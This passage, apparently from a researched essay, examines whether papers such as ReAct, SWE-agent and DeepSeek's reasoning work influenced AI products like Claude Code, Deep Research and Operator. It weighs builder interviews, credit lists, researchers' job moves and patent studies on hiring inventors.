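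OpenAI's announcement gave other labs a reason to think a large training run was worth paying for. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model released in December 2024, so the final training probably took place after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek may therefore have had its own algorithm but been encouraged by OpenAI's success to pay for a large run. If so, "independently" is accurate for the algorithm but too strong for the decision to scale it up.

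OpenAI had also published research that might have helped DeepSeek. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observers thought that OpenAI had trained o1 on human-produced examples of step-by-step reasoning, an approach its researchers had described in a 2023 paper. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples, and Guo and colleagues deliberately avoided using a neural network to grade its reasoning, whether step by step or as a whole. This is evidence against their having based their method on the 2023 paper, though they could have read it and decided to try something else.

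Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* lists blog posts, a system card and documentation as the material released with o1. This material did not explain how the model was made, so *o1 a technical primer* explored four hypotheses about how it worked.

DeepSeek might also have copied from OpenAI's models instead of its publications. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can transfer abilities without revealing how the first company produced them. Pachocki says OpenAI hid o1's reasoning primarily to keep it useful for monitoring the model, and secondarily to prevent distillation. DeepSeek could therefore have collected answers and summaries from the product, but not the raw chains of thought.

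In exchanges with *Nature*'s referees, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said in a Scientific American article that it was impossible to be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without such examples. Successful replications give less reason to think that DeepSeek used OpenAI's examples, but they can't rule it out.

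Guo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some of the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which they say they did not include intentionally. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1 needs a model that already guesses fairly well. OpenAI's answers might have improved the base model's guesses, and so made DeepSeek's method work better, even if DeepSeek had found the method by itself.

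The accusations against DeepSeek became stronger in 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to train its next model and had found new ways to conceal it, according to Taipei Times (2026). This is compatible with Chen's statement, which was about ideas and an earlier model. In written testimony for a hearing that April, Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack", citing a DeepSeek paper on its use of external data. Guo and colleagues describe accidentally collecting OpenAI-generated text from the web, which would not amount to an attack. These later accounts give no reason to doubt that DeepSeek had GRPO first.

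### Multiple discovery

Different people often arrive at the same idea. In a 1961 paper, Robert Merton argued that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Of the 264 multiples he had examined with Elinor Barber, 179 were made by two people or groups, 51 by three, and two by as many as nine. Merton reasoned that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, several of them are likely to solve it at about the same time.

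Developers of AI agents use similar models, test them on the same benchmarks and run into the same failures. A later product is therefore fairly likely to resemble a paper even without influence, so the resemblance is weaker evidence that the developer used the paper.

But discoveries made close together are not always independent. On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented Kimi k1.5. Both companies had used reinforcement learning to train their models to reason. Neither could have copied the other's finished paper, but both had seen o1 four months earlier.

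Publication dates can also mislead readers about who had an idea first. Charles Darwin had worked out natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript in 1858 with much the same theory. *On the Origin of Species* came out more than a year after Wallace's paper, so someone who knew only those two dates might conclude that Darwin took the theory from Wallace.

Merton also pointed out that many multiples leave no record, because scientists who learn that someone else has solved their problem often stop working on it. Similarly, a company engineer who is a few weeks from finishing a method may abandon it when a university group publishes the same method, and build on the group's code instead. The product would then contain clear evidence that the company used the published work, even though the paper had saved the company only those few weeks.

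## Researchers who moved between universities and AI companies

A company can learn a method by hiring one of the people who developed it. Shunyu Yao, first author on the ReAct paper, later worked on both Operator and Deep Research, so OpenAI's agent teams included someone who knew the paper well. But the dates make it unlikely that he started Deep Research, and he also brought skills and plans that were not in his papers.

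### From Princeton to OpenAI and Tencent

On his Princeton web page, Yao described himself as a PhD student advised by Karthik Narasimhan. Besides ReAct, his work from those years includes Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and abandons the weaker ones. He also worked on SWE-agent and is the fifth of seven authors on its paper. On a later page, Yao lists the SWE-agent paper and calls himself a researcher at OpenAI, which confirms that the Princeton student and the OpenAI employee are the same person.

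Yao is the only person OpenAI credits as a core contributor to both Deep Research and Operator.

The Chinese technology company Tencent announced on 17 December 2025 that it had appointed Yao chief AI scientist, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). He still held the post in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026).

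The date he joined OpenAI is less certain. Tech Buzz China's profile *YAO Shunyu* (2026) gives June 2024, while other accounts give August. An AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page also gives June, but it adds little support because it dates the Tencent appointment to 2024, a year too early.

Accounts of his next move differ too. Tech Buzz China reports that he left OpenAI in September 2025, while Zheng (郑, 2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, dates his arrival at Tencent to December. Such gaps can arise when one writer uses the date a person accepts a job and another uses the first day at work or the date of the public announcement.

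### Hiring dates and project dates

Three weeks after Deep Research launched, Isa Fulford, one of its two research leads, gave an interview that Sequoia Capital published as *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Fulford thought the project had begun "maybe around a year ago", which would be about February 2024.

| Event | If Yao joined in June 2024 | If Yao joined in August 2024 |
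|---|---|---|
| Work on Deep Research begins, about February 2024 | 4 months before he joined | 6 months before |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview, September 2024 | 3 months after he joined | 1 month after |
| OpenAI releases Operator, January 2025 | 7 months after | 5 months after |
| OpenAI releases Deep Research, February 2025 | 8 months after | 6 months after |

Whether Yao arrived in June or August, the project had already begun. Fulford's estimate is loose, but it would have to be wrong by at least four months for him to have been there at the start. Fulford also named Yash Patil and Thomas Dimson as the first collaborators. It is therefore very unlikely that Yao started Deep Research as an employee.

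He could still have changed the product a good deal, since he was at OpenAI for the last half or two-thirds of the project. The ReAct paper could also have influenced Deep Research before he arrived. It had been public for 16 months by February 2024, and Fulford and Patil could have used it without meeting its author.

They might also have heard from Yao before he joined, because researchers give talks and companies interview candidates months in advance. The slides for his thesis talk, *Language Agents*, include a screenshot of papers submitted on 29 February 2024, so he was still presenting his doctoral work at about the time the project began or later. Another screenshot shows an expense claim for "OpenAI credits for research", so he was spending research money on the company's models.

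The same comparison is not possible for Operator without a start date for the project. Work may well have begun long before Yao arrived, because OpenAI already had people working on agents that use the web. MIT Technology Review's conference biography *Reiichiro Nakano* describes Nakano's main interest "over the past few years" as connecting AI systems to the real world, first with WebGPT and then with Operator.

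### ReAct's ties to Google and OpenAI

Yao's career is more complicated than a case of university research moving into industry, because he worked on ReAct during his Google internship. Any advantage that OpenAI gained by hiring him was partly one that Google had had since 2022.

Knowledge had also moved from OpenAI to Princeton. In the interview *Language Agents: From Reasoning to Acting*, Yao said Narasimhan had been the second author of the paper on GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, while a visiting scientist at the company. Narasimhan then became a professor at Princeton and took on Yao, who knew nothing about language processing at the time. Some of the knowledge Yao later brought to OpenAI may therefore have originated there.

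These connections make it harder to say what would have happened without the publication. If nobody had published ReAct, OpenAI could still have heard about it from Yao, Narasimhan or someone it hired from Google.

### Skills and plans that are not in the papers

Besides published methods, a researcher who changes jobs may bring knowledge of which experiments failed, how to design a good training task and when a high score is probably a mistake. They also bring ideas about what to do next. Yao's *Research Statement* described future research directions as well as his earlier work. A company that hired him could have benefited from those plans even if it had never used ReAct.

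Josh Tobin, who appeared in the Deep Research interview with Fulford, had rejoined OpenAI about six months earlier from a startup that had built agents by fixing the sequence of steps in advance. He had found that such agents soon broke down in real use. People who have seen such failures can save a company months by telling it what not to try, but the failures seldom lead to a citable paper.

Yao's work at Tencent is another example. According to Zheng, he got the company to design its language model together with Yuanbao, its consumer app, and to care less about public rankings. He also removed a lot of unhelpful data before Tencent trained a new model, Hy3. None of these changes depends on ReAct, Tree of Thoughts or SWE-agent. Zheng's article relies partly on Tencent, which has reason to praise its chief scientist, but the changes it describes are specific enough to show how a person can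 influence a product without applying their own published methods.

ReAct may still have influenced Operator by making Yao well known. If OpenAI hired him because of the paper, and his skills then helped it release Operator sooner, the paper sped up Operator's release even if nobody on the team used its method. This influence would leave no trace in the product's design. To estimate it, one would need to know whether OpenAI would have hired Yao anyway and, if not, how much the person hired instead would have achieved.

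Biographies often leave out these possibilities. Innovators Under 35's award profile *Shunyu Yao* describes ReAct and the benchmarks he helped create, then introduces his work on Operator and Deep Research with the words "Building on this foundation". The profile's only evidence of influence is that the papers came first, but readers could easily conclude that the products came out of them.

### What contributor lists record

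OpenAI's credits for o1 sort names by team and, for the research team, by level of contribution, with categories such as "foundational", "core" and "contributors". They do not give anyone's tasks, dates, previous employers or papers. Yao is not on the list, though he had joined the company before it released o1-preview. His absence may only mean that he arrived too late or worked on something else, and OpenAI also thanks every employee it has not named.

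A person's level does not show when they joined a project either. Patil and Dimson worked on Deep Research near its beginning, but both are listed at its lowest level, along with dozens of others. Yao joined later and is listed at a higher level. The levels may reflect how much work people did, but OpenAI does not explain them.

Six of the nine foundational contributors to OpenAI's Deep Research also appear in the o1 credits, but none of Operator's six foundational research contributors do. The comparison supports OpenAI's statement that it trained Deep Research with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, and it suggests that Operator came from a different group. Both products therefore had strong sources inside the company, which makes it harder to credit either to one new employee.

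Even this comparison requires care because the credits give names inconsistently. "Scott McKinney" in the o1 credits is "Scott Mayer McKinney" in the Deep Research credits, so a search for exact matches would find five people in common instead of six. Fulford is "Isa" in one product's credits and "Isabella" in the other's. The o1 credits also spell one person's surname in two ways.

### Two researchers named Shunyu Yao

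Shunyu Yao, the inventor of ReAct, has the same name as another AI researcher, who trained as a theoretical physicist at Stanford, worked at Anthropic and then moved to Google DeepMind. On his website, the second Yao lists research at Anthropic on agentic coding and tool use, which he says went into Claude 3.7. Anthropic introduced Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so someone who matched researchers only by name could wrongly conclude that the inventor of ReAct had helped to train the model behind Claude Code.

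This false link would be hard to spot because the subject and the dates both fit. Both men also studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and left their American employers in September 2025. Their names differ in Chinese, however. The ReAct researcher is 姚顺雨 and the physicist is 姚顺宇, and the last characters sound alike but mean "rain" and "universe". Tech Buzz China's profile of the physicist, *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026), notes that he is not the Yao at Tencent.

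Automated databases can also miss real links. The entry *Shunyu Yao* in one such database lists his affiliations as Princeton and OpenAI but credits him with "at least 4 papers" from 2022 and 2023. In his thesis slides, Yao counted seven conference papers from those years.

In a large search, even a low rate of mistaken identity matters. Suppose a company credits 200 people, four of whom wrote papers on agents, and each of the others has a 1% chance of sharing a name with someone who did. The search would find four true links and about two false ones, so about a third would be wrong. Checking each person's own web page would remove most of the errors.

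### Studies of inventors who changed firms

Economists have used patents to measure what firms gain from hiring inventors. The main difficulty is that a firm may hire someone because it already values that person's ideas. It would then use the ideas more than other firms do, even if the hire made no difference. OpenAI may have hired Yao for this reason.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with this by looking at citations both before and after each move. They took 3,976 American patents from the 1980s whose inventors later joined another firm. They matched each one with a control, a patent from the same year and field whose inventor had stayed put. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent. The calculation, called difference-in-differences, is in simplified form

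$$\text{effect} = (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

where $R$ is the hiring firm's rate of citing the recruit's patents and $C$ is its rate of citing the controls. Suppose that $R$ rises from 2 to 7 citations a year and $C$ from 1 to 2. The estimated effect is 5 − 1 = 4. Someone who looked only at the period after the move would get 7 − 2 = 5, and would wrongly credit the hire with a difference of one citation that existed beforehand.

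Singh and Agrawal found that hiring firms had cited their future recruits' patents more than the controls even before the move. After allowing for this difference, they estimated that hiring an inventor increased the firm's use of that person's earlier patents by 202%. In the published version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), the estimate is 219%. The absolute numbers are small. For every 100 patents, the hiring firm's citations rose from 1.4 a year to about 4.

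Almost half of the increase came from the recruits, who cited their own earlier patents in their new work. Much of the rest came from their immediate collaborators, and the recruits' share stayed high for years. If OpenAI resembled these firms, ReAct's influence after Yao's arrival would have been greatest in the parts of Operator and Deep Research that he worked on, but the credits do not identify those parts.

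One reason not to apply the 202% to ReAct is that the hiring firm hardly ever cited the typical patent in the study, so there was plenty of room for an increase. ReAct was already famous among people who built agents. If there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would have used it without hiring Yao, hiring him could not have tripled that chance. Singh and Agrawal also had to estimate when the inventors moved, sometimes from patents four years apart, and they acknowledge that their method does not fully establish cause and effect. A firm that planned to enter a new field might have hired an expert and started reading that expert's patents at the same time.

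Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who moved from American to foreign firms. Knowledge was more likely to move with an engineer when the new employer depended less on its own past work, when the engineer's expertise differed greatly from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology.

Yao's move to OpenAI does not fit these conditions well. OpenAI had been building web-using agents since WebGPT, his expertise was close to the company's, and he worked on two of its most prominent products. The study therefore gives some reason to expect that his move transferred less knowledge than usual, though it covered engineers who moved abroad decades ago, which makes the comparison a distant one.

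Both studies measure whether a firm used a recruit's knowledge, and neither estimates how much sooner the firm finished a product.

### Researchers with two employers

Many AI researchers work for a university and a company at the same time. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 of them, who had written 77,847 papers. At leading AI conferences, papers with corporate involvement averaged 115 citations, while other papers averaged 38. To separate the effect of the companies from that of the researchers they attract, Yue compared papers that the same person had written with a university team and with a company team.

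Corporate involvement raised citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method. Raising the average of 38 by that much would give roughly 43 to 55 citations, still far below 115. Most of the gap therefore exists because companies attract researchers whose papers would do well anyway. Yue attributes the remaining effect mainly to company resources, such as computing power and data, and found that company work also drew researchers towards commercially valuable topics.

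One of Yue's examples is distillation. Researchers at Cornell published a version of the technique in 2006. Nearly a decade later, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google extended it to neural networks, using the company's private speech and image data and its computing power. The idea had been public since 2006, but no one had shown how well it worked at scale until a group with the necessary resources took it up.

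Yue's study is about how companies affect research, so it cannot show how research affects products, but it suggests that a paper like ReAct should not count as purely academic. Yao and his co-authors tested the method on Google's PaLM, which was not public when the paper appeared. Without Google, Princeton might have published a weaker version of ReAct or less convincing results for the same idea, and other companies might have taken longer to notice it.

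## Interviews with the people who built the products

Unlike a list of credits, the people who built an agent can explain what prompted the project and which designs the team tried and dropped. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, and Isa Fulford, who helped start Deep Research at OpenAI, have described how their products began. Neither traces the product to a paper, and both describe models that had become good enough to make something new worth trying.

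### Claude Code's accidental start

In Latent Space's 2025 podcast episode *Claude Code*, the hosts asked Cherny whether he'd had a master plan, and he said no. After joining Anthropic, he had tried out uses of the model through the public API, which outside customers also use. One experiment ran in a terminal, where it commented on his music and explained what was on his video player. Once he gave it access to the terminal and the ability to write code, he used it every day. The core team then started using it, followed by engineers and researchers across the company.

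Cherny described the technical steps in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026). The program began as a chatbot, and he put it in the terminal to avoid building a graphical interface. He then gave the model a single tool, which let it run commands in bash, a command language that programmers use in the terminal. He asked the model what music he was listening to, not knowing whether it could find out, and it wrote a short script that queried his music player. The second tool was for editing files.

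According to Traces' *Summary*, a machine-written digest of another Cherny interview, he copied the bash tool from the documentation. If so, part of Claude Code came from published material, though presumably Anthropic's own. Whoever wrote the documentation may have known the research on agents, but Cherny could have copied the tool without knowing that research.

### Clide and Anthropic's earlier work on coding

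In later interviews, Cherny described an important predecessor of Claude Code, an internal research project called Clide. He told Every, for *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), that as a new employee he had written his first pull request (a proposed change to shared code) by hand. The colleague helping him settle in rejected it and told him to use Clide, which produced the change from a description of the task. Cherny was used to tools that completed a line or two at a time and hadn't known that a model could do this. Later, once his terminal chatbot was working, he decided to build "a little Clide".

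Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer much the same story, adding that Clide was "not agentic" and that he needed half a day to learn how to use it. Clide seems to have given him a goal more than a design. He had seen a program turn a description into a finished change, but by his account, the loop in which the model chooses its own commands came from the experiment with bash. Cherny is not the right source for what Clide's developers had read.

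(Anyone searching for Clide should know that automatic captions often spell it "Clyde" and turn Claude Code into "quad code".)

Anthropic was already interested in coding tools before Cherny's experiment. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he said that nobody had asked him for a terminal program, but that the company had long bet on coding. His team vaguely knew it wanted a coding product, and his job was to work out what it should be. "No master plan" fairly describes how the terminal program came about, but it would be misleading about the company.

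字母榜's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, covers an earlier period. It retells a history of Claude Code that Anthropic compiled in July 2026. Dawn Drain, who joined the company in 2021, spent most of her first three years trying to produce a model that could write code at least as well as she could. By 2022 Anthropic was also working on an assistant for the code editor VS Code that answered questions with several suggestions. Drain and colleagues who worked on reinforcement learning connected the model to a persistent command line in an isolated environment, so that it could run its code and see the output. The article describes this work before the events of 2023, so it probably happened around the time the ReAct paper came out.

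This history is relevant to Cherny's remark that the model "just wants to use tools". That tendency comes from the model's training, but Cherny built the harness. If a paper had influenced the training, he could honestly describe how Claude Code was made without mentioning the paper.

### Ideas the team knew about and ideas from Claude

Cherny comes close to saying that the team knew the research on memory and did not follow it. He told Latent Space that they had had "crazy ideas about like memory architectures", that there was a large literature and many outside products, and that they wanted to draw on all of it. But they shipped a plain text file, CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the model's context. This is good evidence that the team had encountered the research and fairly good evidence that they did not use it. The reading might still have helped them, since people who know what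 an elaborate design involves can reject it sooner.

The team reached a similar result with compaction, which shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model. They tried rewriting the results of old tool calls and cutting old messages, then settled on asking Claude to summarise the earlier conversation. Cherny did not say where the rejected options came from.

He did say that Anthropic's staff used and liked rival coding tools. One of the hosts compared CLAUDE.md to the rules files in Cursor, an AI code editor. Aider, another coding assistant, already ran in the terminal. An idea could therefore pass from a paper into a rival's product and then into Claude Code without anyone at Anthropic reading the paper.

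In Claude Code's bash mode, a user can type an exclamation mark to run a command directly, and Claude sees the output. Cherny told Every that he was tired of switching between two terminals and asked Claude for ideas, and that Claude came up with the exclamation mark. The text editor Vim has used the same symbol for the same purpose for decades, so the model may well have picked it up from text about Vim or a similar program. Cherny can identify Claude as the immediate source, but he can't trace the idea back through the training data. Other features probably have the same problem, because he said as early as the Latent Space interview that Claude had written 80% to 90% of Claude Code.

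The product also changes so fast that interviewees may remember components it no longer has. In the Y Combinator interview, Cherny said that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. In that time, the team could have added a component based on a paper and then removed it.

### Deep Research and the alternative its builders rejected

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Fulford began her explanation of Deep Research with OpenAI's reasoning models. She recalled that the company was having a lot of success training models to think before responding, mostly in mathematics and science. She and her colleagues thought the same training could support longer tasks in which a model takes actions. They chose online research because many people do it and it requires judgement about sources. Fulford and Yash Patil built a demonstration, and the team then began applying the training methods for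 reasoning models to browsing tasks.

The finished product runs on a version of OpenAI's o3 model. The team trained it further on difficult browsing tasks they had collected and on other reasoning tasks, and gave it a browser and a tool for running Python code. Fulford doubted that anyone could write a program as flexible as the strategies the model learned, because a researcher can't predict what the next web page will contain.

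When the interviewers asked about the product's origin, Josh Tobin, who leads it with Fulford, said that this was before his time. But his startup had used the main alternative, fixed sequences, which he described as graphs of operations in which language models make decisions at some points. The designer of such a graph has to anticipate every situation, and the models often decide poorly because nobody trained them on those decisions. Fulford still thought hand-built logic made sense for predictable work, and Tobin would still use ordinary code for firm rules, such as keeping a model away from a certain database.

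This contrast is evidence that the team did not follow published designs for workflows, but it is not evidence against ReAct's influence. Tobin describes Deep Research as thinking about the request, searching, reading and then deciding what to search for next, and that description also fits ReAct quite well.

### Yao's account of ReAct

Shunyu Yao, by then at OpenAI, discussed ReAct in a podcast interview soon after the release of o1-preview. The guest host was Harrison Chase of LangChain, the programming library that helped spread the method. Chase said "ReAct" could mean a specific way of writing prompts, the general idea of thinking before acting, or the even more general idea of taking actions in a loop. That way of writing prompts had largely fallen out of use, and he no longer knew whether to call current agents ReAct agents.

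Yao answered that ReAct was "more implicitly used than explicitly used". He saw two contributions in the paper. He thought it was the first to demonstrate a single general method for acting in many different environments, though that idea had since become trivial. It also paired tool use with written reasoning, which he considered less trivial and most important when a tool was unlike anything in the model's training.

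Yao also said the idea came from his work early in his doctorate on text adventure games, in which a player reads a description and types a command. Programs trained by reinforcement learning played for millions of steps without understanding the text. Yao wanted his agents to think as a person would, for example "I need the sword before I can fight the monster". His prototype, from around November 2021, did not work well because the games were too hard. During his internship at Google he applied the idea to Wikipedia questions and simpler games, where it worked.

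If Yao has the date right, the prototype existed about a month before OpenAI published WebGPT, so the loops in the two projects probably originated independently. But he was recalling the date almost three years later, qualified it with "I think", and benefits from an early date. Emails or experiment logs from 2021 would be better evidence.

Chase's three meanings also show how an author can overstate a paper's influence without saying anything false. Hardly any current product uses the prompts from the ReAct paper, but almost every agent takes actions in a loop, so the paper seems more influential under a broader definition. Authors also tend to hear from people who liked their paper, and seldom from engineers who reached the same design without it. Yao was fairly restrained about his paper's influence, volunteering that part of his contribution had become trivial.

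### Open credit, and silence

Some builders do credit a paper. In the same interview with Yao, Chase said that when he was starting LangChain, he and the people he talked to were already trying to get language models to call outside programs and wanted to make this more reliable. ReAct appealed to him because it was a step in that direction and was simple and general. LangChain's first demonstration of the method probably had a search tool and a calculator.

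Chase's testimony is about as direct as evidence of use gets, but he describes a group already working on the problem, so it doesn't show how long they would have taken without the paper. Developers choosing a library may also be reassured to find a well-known method in it, which gave LangChain a reason to be open that Anthropic and OpenAI lack.

Cherny credited published work more loosely. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that letting the model run programs, instead of confining it to one component of a larger program, was a corollary of the "bitter lesson". The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Cherny may have had the essay in mind when he built the tool or noticed the connection afterwards.

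Tobin made nearly the same argument to Sequoia Capital. He said that people think they can write something smarter than what the model does, but that models usually come up with better solutions as the field progresses. He said he had seen people learn this lesson over and over again, and he did not attribute it to anyone. He may have read Sutton, heard the argument from colleagues, or learned it from his startup's failures. Once an idea is common knowledge, even someone who first met it in print may no longer associate it with an author.

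Fulford's silence about ReAct is weak evidence for a similar reason. When she explained the product's origin, she did not mention WebGPT either, although it was OpenAI's own work. That omission does not show that nobody on the team knew about it. OpenAI's staff were certainly following outside research on agents. Yao recalled that the company approached the lead author of Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes down lessons from its failures, when he was still a second-year undergraduate.

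Podcast hosts usually ask how a product started, which invites a story about people, and seldom ask which papers the builders were reading. If an interviewee doesn't mention a paper, that is therefore only weak evidence that it had no influence, as is a citation missing from a system card. A "no" in reply to a direct question would be much stronger evidence.

### How far to trust Cherny and Fulford

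The journalist Casey Newton suggested to Cherny that nobody had told him to build a coding product and that he was only trying to learn the API, and Cherny confirmed it. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) also describes Claude Code as his side project. Counting Latent Space, Every, The Pragmatic Engineer and Y Combinator, six outlets have covered his story, but he is the only witness. If one interview triples the odds that a claim is true, interviews with six independent witnesses would multiply them by $3^6 = 729$, but six interviews with Cherny may do little more than triple them.

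He is an excellent source on the early harness because he worked on it alone for the first three months. He is a much less direct source on Clide's design and the years of training before he arrived. Fulford was more directly involved in both halves of her product, since she was there for the first demonstration and her team trained the model. She is less well placed to explain where OpenAI's reasoning methods came from.

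Specific details are stronger evidence when someone could check them. Anthropic's records may still contain the rejected pull request, and the colleague who rejected it could confirm the story. Some of Cherny's smaller details vary. He said in one interview that Clide took a minute to start and in another that it took 40 seconds, and he has said both that its first attempt needed a fix and that it worked straight away. Such differences are normal in honest recollection. Fulford gives fewer details and only a vague starting date, but she doesn't claim to remember more than she does.

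Documents support Fulford's account fairly well. The credits for o1 and Deep Research overlap, and OpenAI's chief scientist recalls that the reasoning work first gave convincing results in mid-2023, which also fits her account. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but the company did not compile its credits to support her story. Cherny's chronology is less precise. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that tool use had "just" come out when he tried it, but Anthropic had made it generally available in May 2024, and he joined that September.

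Cherny's accounts differ more seriously on how useful the early tool was. He told Latent Space that it suddenly felt very useful once it could code. In the Y Combinator interview, he said that at first it couldn't really code, and that even in February 2025 it wrote perhaps 10% of his code. This matters for acceleration because an earlier paper on harness design would have saved Anthropic little time if the product needed a better model first. But Cherny also spoke of a "product overhang", meaning that models could already do more than any existing product let them. In that case, a good design published a year earlier might have let Anthropic release a weaker Claude Code sooner.

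Fulford likewise told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI "finally had models", or a way of training them, that could take on such tasks. Her remark and Cherny's are some of the most useful testimony available about timing, and they suggest that the model was the main constraint, though companies that sell models would be expected to say this. A published training method, as opposed to a harness design, could still have made the products possible sooner.

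Both speakers benefit from the stories they tell. Cherny's account of an accidental origin presents him as the inventor of a hit that nobody had asked for, and his emphasis on a simple harness makes Anthropic's model look good. Fulford's case for end-to-end training favours companies that can afford it. Both are more believable when they give credit to others. Cherny had no need to mention Clide, and when the interviewers asked Fulford whether Deep Research was her idea, she shared the credit with her first collaborators.

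Litigation can produce better evidence than a podcast. A witness answers under oath, a lawyer can insist on a direct answer, and internal messages show what people wrote at the time instead of what they remember. However, lawyers ask about what is in dispute, and a case about copyright or a company's ownership may never cover an agent's design. An internal message that linked to a paper and proposed building its method would be strong evidence of use. A dated project plan that listed what the team was still waiting for would be more valuable for judging whether research sped up the product's development.

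## Developer documentation and source code

Neither Cherny nor Fulford traced their product to a paper, but Anthropic acknowledged in a post for developers that it had built an agent on a university's research code. The company used that agent for a benchmark test and did not sell it. A later post links the agent to Claude Code, though more loosely than a quick reading of the two posts would suggest.

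### From SWE-agent to Claude Code

The research code came from SWE-agent, which a group at Princeton announced in March 2024, according to the timeline on SWE-bench's website. The group argued that programming tools suit people and that a model works better with its own agent-computer interface (ACI). For example, SWE-agent's file viewer showed the model about 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejected changes that broke the program's syntax. The agent solved 12.47% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub.

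Seven months later, Anthropic described its own agent in *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers have confirmed are solvable. In each task, an agent receives a copy of a project from just before someone fixed a problem, and the benchmark grades the agent's repair with the tests that came with the real fix. Anthropic's agent had a prompt and two tools, one for running bash commands and one for viewing and editing files. The company wrote that it had "used the SWE-Agent framework as a foundation for our agent code".

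Anthropic's description of SWE-agent as a "foundation" for its benchmark agent is conclusive evidence that it used SWE-agent, since the company had nothing to gain by crediting it falsely. It is less clear what "foundation" covers, but it probably means the code that sets up a task, carries out the model's commands and records the results. Anthropic's logs label the steps as thought, action and observation, the terms used in ReAct, although the model did not have to follow that order. The labels may well have come with SWE-agent's code.

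Anthropic designed the prompt and the tools itself. To edit a file, the model supplies a passage and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the passage occurs exactly once. Otherwise the model gets an error message and tries again. Anthropic chose this rule after trying several alternatives. It also made the tool require full file paths, because the model sometimes got relative paths wrong after changing directory. The Princeton group recommended this kind of interface design, but the details came from Anthropic's tests.

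In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (April 2026), Lance Martin of the company's Claude Platform team recalls the benchmark result and the two tools, then adds that "Claude Code is grounded in these same tools". Martin doesn't mention SWE-agent. "Grounded" could mean that Claude Code reused the tools' code, that its builders followed their design, or only that it has tools of the same kind. Cherny's recollection that he started with a bash tool and then added one for editing files is consistent with all three readings.

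Bash is decades old, so its presence in both agents is weak evidence of descent. The editing rule is more specific. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code's source code from March 2026 also replaces a passage only if it matches exactly and occurs once. This supports Martin's account, though some rival harnesses use exact matching too.

The two posts therefore don't establish that SWE-agent influenced Claude Code. Anthropic took code from SWE-agent for the benchmark agent, but the tools it says it carried into Claude Code were its own designs. SWE-agent is also written in Python and Claude Code in TypeScript, so Anthropic could not have copied the code in unchanged. The idea that a model's tools deserve careful design could have passed from Princeton to the product, but neither post says that it did.

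Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that Claude Code's tools descend from the benchmark agent's, and a 50% chance that SWE-agent influenced the design of the benchmark agent's tools. If the two are independent, the chance that SWE-agent influenced Claude Code by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall connection can therefore be doubtful even with two statements from the company itself as evidence.

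The benchmark agent was also much simpler than the product. It worked alone until the model decided it had finished or ran out of context. By March 2026, Claude Code had 43 tools and a system for asking the user's permission, and it could start other agents. Even if Claude Code had incorporated the whole benchmark agent, most of the product would have come from elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much time SWE-agent saved Anthropic. Without it, the company's engineers could have written their own code to run the benchmark or taken code from another open-source agent. That suggests SWE-agent saved them weeks at most, and on a test rather than a product. The saving could have been larger if the Princeton paper persuaded Anthropic to work on its tools at all, but confirming that would require knowing what the engineers were planning before they read it.

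### When Anthropic published the benchmark post

Anthropic's post had appeared by 31 October 2024, when *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Elevates Performance on SWE-bench Verified* (Ding, 2024) summarised its results and mentioned its description of the agent. A Japanese translation dates the original to 6 January 2025, which may be when Anthropic added the post to its engineering blog.

Other evidence points to the autumn of 2024. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a blog post from 31 December 2024, discusses Anthropic's SWE-bench leaderboard entry, whose name includes the date 22 October. The model's version number contains the same date, so the date may refer to the model and not the agent. Latent Space's *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer Use, and Building SOTA Agents*, an interview with Anthropic's Erik Schluntz, came out before a conference that December.

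Anthropic used SWE-agent's code at least seven weeks before it published "Building effective agents", its guide for developers, on 19 December 2024. Relying on the January date would wrongly suggest that the company set out its views on agent-computer interfaces before it used the code.

### Who gets credit for the agent-computer interface

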